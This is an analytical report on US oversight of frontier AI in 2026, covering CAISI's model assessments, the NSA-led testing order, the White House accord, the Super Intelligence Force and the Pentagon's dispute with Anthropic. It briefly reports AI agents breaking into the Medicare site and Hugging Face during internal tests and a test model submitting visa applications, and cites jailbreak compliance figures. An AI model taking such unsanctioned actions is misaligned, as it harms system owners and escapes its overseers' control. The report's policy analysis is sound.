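The reports also serve trade policy. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI reported that the most secure one had complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. Lutnick commented that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The assessment of GLM-5.2 reports that Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion since January and that its revenue doubles every year. Those figures would interest an official who decides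 on export controls, but they don't show whether the model is safe. Another bureau of the Commerce Department had already put Z.ai on its export blacklist in January 2025, and Lutnick told CAISI in his statement to collaborate with that bureau. By July 2026 the administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of copying American models' abilities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

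Some politicians value the reports for this reason. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, includes a letter in which Budd, a Republican, praises CAISI for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

CAISI's measurements can be right despite its mixed motive, and it seems to have treated GLM-5.2 fairly. It said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with published weights when it was released, and it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Britain's institute, which has less to gain from an American lead, reached a similar estimate of how far the best Chinese models trailed in hacking.

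CAISI publishes more about weaknesses in foreign models than in American ones. It described a foreign developer's weaknesses in a 21-page report, but it usually reports an American developer's weaknesses to the developer. Even so, it may well examine American models more closely than Chinese ones, since it gets them early and with some safeguards off.

### A role in government purchasing

In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a GSA platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI models. NIST describes this as helping to evaluate AI during federal procurement.

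It makes sense for agencies to share one competent tester. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that most agencies lack the expertise and equipment to test a frontier model themselves, and that no agency wants to be the one that chose the model behind a major cyberattack. Testing for them could also give CAISI some of a buyer's leverage, which would partly make up for its lack of legal powers.

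CAISI risks coming to think like a buyer. The GSA wants agencies to adopt AI, and a tester who raises serious problems late in a purchase will be unpopular with everyone involved. A good result is also worth money to the developer, so firms have more reason to press CAISI for one. CAISI could reduce both problems by publishing its criteria before it tests and its results afterwards. It doesn't seem to have published any evaluation made for USAi, so outsiders can't tell whether a poor result has ever kept a model off the platform.

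Politics may matter more than test results. During a dispute with Anthropic that no CAISI evaluation would have settled, the administration ordered the whole government to stop using the firm's technology, though a court temporarily blocked the order.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) was the first to report, on 23 April, that the department no longer planned to appoint him. An official thanked Burns and said the department was going in a different direction. The department instead appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and said he would bring the scientific leadership CAISI needed.

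According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post gave another reason the next day, reporting that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites The Hill, which reported that the White House had pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. But the Daily Signal's sources said he was still completing the formalities of joining. The accounts agree that the government picked Burns and quickly dropped him.

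If the reports are right, the White House was applying a test of loyalty when it objected to a former Anthropic employee as director of CAISI. It reportedly objected only to Anthropic, the developer with which the administration was quarrelling. A conflict of interest could be a respectable reason to reject such a candidate, since the director oversees tests of Anthropic's models and someone who recently worked there might favour his old colleagues or still own shares. But that reason would apply to OpenAI as well, and the usual remedy is to make the director sell the shares and stay out of decisions about the firm. The next director would have learned that he could lose the job if he was thought to be close to the wrong firm, which might also make him wary of publishing a result that favoured Anthropic.

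Fall left after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July, and the Commerce Department confirmed it. Khanna's letter says that press reports indicate the White House forced him out too, but the public evidence for this is weaker than in Burns's case. Arvind Raman became the center's acting director while remaining director of NIST.

### The instruction to stop publishing

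On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Tillipman summarises the explanation in that report, which was that the halt would last while the government put the order into effect. Testing continued. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials who gave the instruction included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some of their colleagues complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. (The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models need special handling, and NIST is only consulted.)

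The halt was partial. NIST (2026) released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It found that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. By mid-November the centre had also issued guidance on how to prepare for incidents during the training and testing of AI. The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" therefore overstates the halt, but the centre has published no new assessment devoted to an American model since June.

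It is hard to say how much the instruction itself changed, because CAISI had published little about American models before June. The clearest loss concerns Chinese models. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to test whether they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI did so for DeepSeek in 2025, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 has no such test, and Khanna asked Lutnick whether there would be any more. CAISI's managers would be unlikely to have dropped the test that embarrasses China most if the center existed only to make Chinese products look bad.

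CAISI could publish its assessments without the details that would help an attacker. Britain's institute did this with its Zero Energy results. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 even included hacking scores for three American models for comparison.

Another part of NIST has begun to offer its own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July on the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data that nobody else has. This seems to be the programme that NIST describes as a "sequestered" testbed for researchers, run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. The platform may add to public knowledge of ordinary performance, but it does not replace CAISI's access to unreleased models.

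### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

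The report also said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, in April, around the time of Burns's removal and well before the instruction to stop publishing. If the report is right, Cairncross was already one of the centre's managers in June, and the Commerce Department had agreed to share control. Cairncross's office later asked developers to hold models back from British testers.

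Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and results that reach the White House quickly could affect a launch. But it leaves almost no distance between the testers and officials who want American developers to win, and this is the strongest support for the argument that the centre has a conflict of interest. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered the centre's findings, but it has published so few that an alteration would be hard to detect.

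In December 2026 the centre still appears to have no permanent director. The administration hasn't said when the centre may resume publishing assessments of American models, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI and Anthropic are also promoting the use of independent evaluation firms, whose access they can limit and whose services they can end. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role that leaves for the government's own tests.

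## US intelligence agencies as judges of frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the main role in deciding which AI models need special handling before release. The Center got only an indirect consulting role, and officials soon told it to stop publishing its assessments.

The NSA, part of the Department of War, now judges the frontier models that could most help its own work. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign computers, and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Since 2010 its director has normally also commanded US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations in other countries' networks.

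### The order, clause by clause

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has five sections. In Section 1, which sets out the policy, the president refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and wants the best and most secure technology in use quickly. These are the aims of a promoter and a customer of AI, and they come before any mention of testing.

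Section 2, on defence, gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to start strengthening military and civilian government networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate.

Section 2(d) led to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury leads it and consults the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws so that teams don't interfere with one another, to check what they find, and to decide which repairs come first. AI developers and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically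 asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Section 3 contains the testing process, which agencies had to design by 1 August.

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | A classified benchmark of hacking ability, and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model" | Where the threshold lies, and how much developers learn about their results |
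| 3(b)(i) | A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered | Which agency answers, and how fast |
| 3(b)(ii) | The government gets a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners" | What agencies may do with the model |
| 3(b)(iii) | The developer and the government together select the trusted partners | The criteria, and who settles a disagreement |
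| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits | Whether officials could impose them under another law |

The NSA's director makes the determination in 3(a) after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, the provision has the director only set the threshold and leaves "the Federal Government" to decide which models exceed it, but the more natural reading is that the director also designates the models. The difference matters little in practice, because the threshold and the test are both secret, and whoever controls them largely determines which models are designated.

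The order counts the 30 days back from a covered model's release to trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early so that they can repair their systems. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order sets no interval between the release to partners and the release to the public.

The threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model.

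Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers or to commit further crimes once inside. A developer whose agent breaks in by accident would probably not be criminally liable, since the main computer crime statute requires intent. Section 5 makes the order depend on existing funds and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer can't use the order to challenge its model's designation.

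### One model's route through the process

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, trains a model called Heron that breaks into simulated company networks in the firm's own tests, so Larkfield asks the government whether the model is covered. NSA testers run the classified benchmark, and Heron scores above the threshold. Larkfield may learn little more than that, because agencies have to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

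Larkfield plans to give Heron to its first outside partners on 15 April, so the government can have it from 16 March. One team measures how well Heron attacks defended networks. A second team uses it to search federal systems for flaws and finds 200 in a common email program. If the second team passes these flaws to the clearinghouse, the program's maker can start fixing them before anyone else has Heron.

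Meanwhile, Larkfield and the officials agree on 40 partners, including banks and a power company. Larkfield also proposes a French hospital group, but the officials object. Nothing in section 3 stops the firm from including the hospitals anyway. But Larkfield drops the hospitals because it hopes to sell Heron to the government, which can make voluntary terms binding through its purchasing.

On 10 April the testers discover that anyone can get around Heron's safeguards with ten minutes of prompting. They can warn Larkfield and ask it to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to require a delay. The partners get Heron on 15 April, and Larkfield could start selling it to the public the next morning. A competitor that never entered the process could publish the weights of an equally capable model that same week. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's possible gaps, along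 with criteria that cover too few models and a review that is too short to find the risks.

The 30-day window would be tight even if every developer took part. Anthropic and OpenAI released five models between 1 and 22 September 2026. If the government had spent the full 30 days before release on each model, it would have had to examine all five at once for nine days in late August. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, but Britain's institute needed five months to build its hardest test.

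### How 90 days became 30

The June order came 17 months after Trump abolished President Biden's reporting rules, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, described it as a full circle. Unlike Biden's rules, however, Trump's are voluntary.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off a first signing of the order because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. He later signed it without a public ceremony. The government has a draft dated 24 May, nine days before the signing, but it remains secret.

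An earlier version reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model instead of 30. The cut fits the reason Trump gave for calling off the signing. It also made the process easier for developers to accept, which matters because they are free to refuse. The Center later estimated that the best Chinese model with published weights was only four months behind in hacking, and a 90-day wait before even the trusted partners got a model would have used up three of those months. The defenders of banks and hospitals would have gained little from the longer wait, since they can't use a model to find flaws in their own systems until they have it.

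Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but with criticisms. The firms' praise suggests that they expected the process to be only a small burden, though it doesn't show that the process is weak. They may also have preferred one federal process to a set of state laws.

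### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin using the framework. CBS News found in September that the framework was still not public. It also noted that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether they had taken part.

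OpenAI is the best-known participant. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 33 days after the framework's deadline, so there was just enough time for a full 30-day window. Britain's institute also tested Astra, and within the month it published how often the model had attacked off-limits targets. The US government doesn't seem to have published anything from its own review.

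In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating in the process, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued a few weeks later. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group feared that officials could review models quickly for firms the White House likes and slowly for the rest. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the group also claimed OpenAI had privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners chosen by the executive branch. A government spokesperson replied that a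 document can be unclassified without being available to everyone.

In September the two sides agreed that Protect Democracy would narrow its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the government refused the whole request and withheld every page. The index that came with the refusal lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

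One of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for it:

- **Exemption 1** covers classified information. TecnoAndroid had reported that only the benchmark was classified and that the framework was not. Either that was wrong, or officials have since classified at least part of the document.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. A 1959 law protects information about the NSA's activities, so giving the agency this job may also make the job easier to hide.
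- **Exemption 5** covers privileged discussion inside the government. It doesn't normally protect a final policy that an agency is applying, and the White House has called the framework finished since August. Here Protect Democracy seems to have its best argument.

No text appears to have been published or leaked since then. The developers who take part must know at least some of the terms, so it is mainly Congress and the public who don't. There is a good reason to hide test questions, but it is much harder to think of one for hiding how long a review lasts or how a bank can apply to become a trusted partner.

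### What the NSA stands to gain

A model that finds unknown software flaws can help the NSA break into foreign systems. Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to a Congressional Research Service summary. The NSA therefore has to judge the same models it has been told to help put into use.

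Designation also gives the government early use of a model, which clause 3(b)(ii) grants for covered models only. The NSA therefore has a reason to favour a lower threshold, which would give it early use of more models. This bias needn't harm the public, since a lower threshold also leads to more testing. But the administration's wish to spare American developers favours a high threshold. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell which motive had more influence.

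The more serious problem is that the agency might not disclose the software flaws it finds. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in its first month with Anthropic's partners, and the order also allows a month. An agency with a comparable model could report every flaw to the clearinghouse, or it could keep the few that would let it into a foreign ministry's network. The government's usual procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose should apply, but its board meets monthly, so the 30-day window could pass between two meetings.

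Secrets of this kind would not last long, because once the partners have the model, they will probably find and repair many of the same flaws. That makes hoarding flaws less valuable, but the agency would then be tempted to use them quickly or to try to keep certain organisations off the list of partners. For example, if the NSA were reading messages through a flaw in a foreign company's routers, it would benefit from delaying that company's access to the model. No public evidence shows that the agency has done either, but such evidence would be hard to find because the government helps to choose the partners and won't disclose who they are.

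The order does make the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use. A rule on use could allow agencies to test a covered model during the 30 days but bar them from using it in operations, which would remove much of the conflict of interest. If the framework contains such a rule, publishing it would probably reassure the public more than publishing any other part, but the government has withheld the whole framework.

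The agencies' conflict of interest over safeguards is weaker than one might expect. An intelligence agency may want a model that helps with attacks, but it can ask the developer for a special version. It has no obvious reason to hide weaknesses in the public version's safeguards, because foreign spies might exploit them.

### Whether the NSA is the right judge

The best argument for having the NSA judge frontier models is that its staff break into well-defended networks for a living, so they are well placed to tell whether a model's attack would succeed against one or only looks impressive in a simulation. The Center has a small budget and would struggle to hire many people with that experience.

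The agency also has information that no civilian tester can get. It knows which weaknesses foreign spies are looking for. It may also hold flaws that nobody else has reported, and these would make an excellent test. If a model finds one without help, it can't have copied the answer from its training data. (The result would also tell the agency that its secret is no longer safe, so this test serves both of its jobs.)

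Secrecy also keeps test questions out of models' training data, so a classified benchmark should stay useful for longer than a public one.

Finally, the clearest example of the complementarity argument is the NSA's duty to defend military and intelligence networks. The agency is worse off if a dangerous model spreads before those networks are ready.

Critics can accept most of these arguments and still object to the arrangement, because the arguments support letting the NSA run tests much more strongly than they support letting its director decide what the results mean. A civilian official could set the threshold after reading the agency's findings. The danger of gaming doesn't justify so much secrecy either. The Center has kept its programming test private while publishing the scores, and a government could also publish its threshold in general terms, such as the ability to take over a defended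 company network without help.

The NSA's expertise is also limited to areas such as codebreaking and hacking. It has no particular skill in judging whether a model misleads patients or encourages a teenager to harm himself. The order doesn't ask it to judge these things, but money and attention may go to the process the White House cares about.

The NSA is subject to some outside checks. The intelligence committees of Congress can demand classified briefings, and the agency has an inspector general. Either could discover that the NSA had misused a model, but could tell the public very little about it, so in practice the public has to take the government's conclusions on trust. In December, for example, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be true, but the government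 includes the NSA, which reads other people's encrypted messages and has been accused before of weakening an encryption standard for its own benefit.

Foreign customers have their own reason to worry. A German hospital that buys an American model may reasonably assume that US intelligence agencies had it first and used it to search for flaws. The White House probably added to this worry when it asked developers to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had finished with them.

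### The White House accord

The June order covers what the government does with a model in the weeks before release, while a separate deal covers the developers' own conduct. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Center, did not sign.

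According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, each company promised to introduce internal controls that track what its AI can do, set up a team to run them, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to supervise the team. The arrangement resembles the system for auditing a listed company's accounts. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

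Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it some. The accord had no public timetable for two months, until officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced one. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended the meeting on xAI's behalf.

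| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | The companies have announced how they will introduce controls that check, among other things, that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for these controls are in place |
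| 31 January 2027 | An independent committee of each company's board has met to review compliance |

The companies committed to the standards, but said only that they "will aim" to hold the committee meetings on time. The deadline for auditors came less than a month after the announcement. An accounting firm can apply a century of rules to a new client, but the auditor of a frontier model must first agree with the developer on what to look for. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Financial audits have the same conflict of interest, but there a regulator can punish the auditor and shareholders can sue. None of the reported milestones requires a company to show its auditor's findings to the government or the public.

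Even so, the controls address the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents break into the Medicare site and Hugging Face during internal tests. An auditor inside the company could at least ask who was reading the logs.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair. Clayton's office oversees US intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Three other officials joined him: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*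 (2026).

Trump tasked the Force with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting the interests of all Americans. The Force therefore has to both promote and oversee AI, and Trump mentioned promotion first.

The Force has 120 days to report to the president. Counted from Trump's announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, which gives 12 February. Either way, the report is due just after the accord's last deadline, so the Force will be able to see whether the companies kept their commitments before it recommends anything stronger.

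Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the report's subjects, including the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The reported charter also includes the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. The president's science advisers will write a separate report on AI risk. Stan reports that, according to the White House, nobody discussed new laws or rules at the first meeting.

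Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Cairncross's office withheld the framework. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

| Member | As overseer | As customer | As promoter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Chairs the Force and helps to run the group on the accord | Leads intelligence agencies that use AI models | Must keep America in the lead |
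| Andrew Ferguson | Heads an agency that can investigate and sue firms for deception or unfair competition | Little direct role | Must review older FTC cases that might burden AI innovation, under the AI Action Plan |
| Emil Michael | Builds the system for reporting incidents | Chooses and develops technology for the military | Must keep the US military's technology ahead of its rivals |
| Scott Kupor | Little direct role, though he can help agencies recruit technical staff | Runs an agency that serves the whole federal workforce | Helped to build a venture capital firm that has invested in AI developers |

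Only Ferguson's agency exists mainly to police companies, and even it has been less independent since March 2025, when Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners. Clayton has done such work before, as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. Unlike the Force, both those bodies can write binding rules and punish firms that break them.

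Kupor used to work at Andreessen Horowitz, which has more than $45 billion in assets according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The Force gives him a say in how the government treats firms that his former colleagues have backed, and nobody of similar rank on it comes from a consumer or civil liberties group. He won't necessarily favour the industry, though, and he may understand it better than most officials.

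Michael's position is the most awkward. A developer that reports an embarrassing breach will be telling one of the Pentagon's most important technology officials, who also influences what the military buys. The firm may report less, or Michael may treat a supplier he needs leniently. He also supervises Project Meridian, an advisory panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. Musk therefore advises Michael on what the military should develop, while one of Musk's companies is supposed to report its AI failures to Michael. In November a federal judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*.

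Bringing these people together has some merit. A single incident may involve espionage, consumer fraud and a military supplier, and Australia's experience shows what happens when agencies don't inform one another. The Force also sounded tougher than the accord. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned developers that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated.

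They did not say what would follow if a developer reported late. Gold (2026) writes in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the Force is concentrating on existing law. That could mean an FTC case against a firm that had misled its customers, but the Force would need a different law to act against a firm that only stayed silent about a breach. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer objected that the Force has no authority from Congress and may produce more publicity than protection. A reporting duty with a fixed deadline would answer part of that complaint. Whether the February report recommends one will be a fair early test of the Force as an overseer.

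## The US government's disputes with Anthropic

The US military began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Emil Michael, who is to collect incident reports from Anthropic and other developers for the Super Intelligence Force, spent the winter of 2025–26 negotiating with the company. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Anthropic sued, which made much of the correspondence public, and Judge Rita Lin describes it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

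### The two uses Anthropic refused

The military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for these customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked the models, and it couldn't change the models or switch them off after delivery. Pentagon officials don't seem to have considered the terms dangerous at the time, since they gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

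In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every limit and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth required such a clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

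Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work but objected to mass domestic surveillance, including using AI to assemble scattered records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of anybody's life. The government can buy such records without a warrant, so he argued that some of this surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

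He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he thought even fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. But he considered current models too unreliable for them. He had offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability, but said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

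Better models could remove the objection to weapons but not the objection to surveillance, which would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was mostly about who had the right to decide how Claude could be used.

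### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy attended, and the government hasn't disputed her account of the meeting. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with any part of the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply things that national defence needs. Scientific American had earlier reported that an unnamed senior official told Axios Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand".

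At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

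Agencies began to follow the order within hours. The GSA removed Claude from its USAi platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked it, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything "ASAP". More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers wrote to ask how the order affected them.

Michael gave the written justification three days later, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable its models or alter their behaviour during a war, and that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

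Michael also had a conflict of interest. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the negotiation. But Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with the company he was assessing.

### What the courts blocked

Hegseth used two laws to make the designation, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One court blocked the designation and the other left it in place, so reports of both outcomes were correct.

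Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of title 41, enacted in 2018, defines the risk more broadly, as one that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

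| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the boycott by military suppliers | Agencies start to cut off Claude |
| 3–5 March | Hegseth signs designations under both laws; the Pentagon gives its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | Military contractors must stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon |
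| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. | None yet |
| 26 March | Lin, in California, temporarily blocks Trump's order, the boycott and the section 3252 designation | Civilian agencies may use Claude again |
| 8 April | The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation | The Pentagon may go on excluding Claude |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims; a permanent injunction follows | Her block becomes permanent |
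| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one | The Pentagon's exclusion stands |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks all of the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case | None yet |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing | None yet |

As of December 2026, Claude is therefore barred from work for the Pentagon but lawful to use elsewhere in the federal government. Contractors may still use it for other customers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises those with defence work to treat the exclusion as binding. The full appeals court doesn't appear to have decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings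 that favoured the executive.

### Why the judges disagreed

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Much of her evidence came from the announcements, in which Trump called the company "radical left" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. She also found that nobody had considered milder measures, although section 3252 requires it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the boycott. It also stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a model already in military use.

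Her ruling doesn't require anyone to buy Claude. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

The judges in Washington first weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the September ruling on the merits, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to do certain things. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson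 dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

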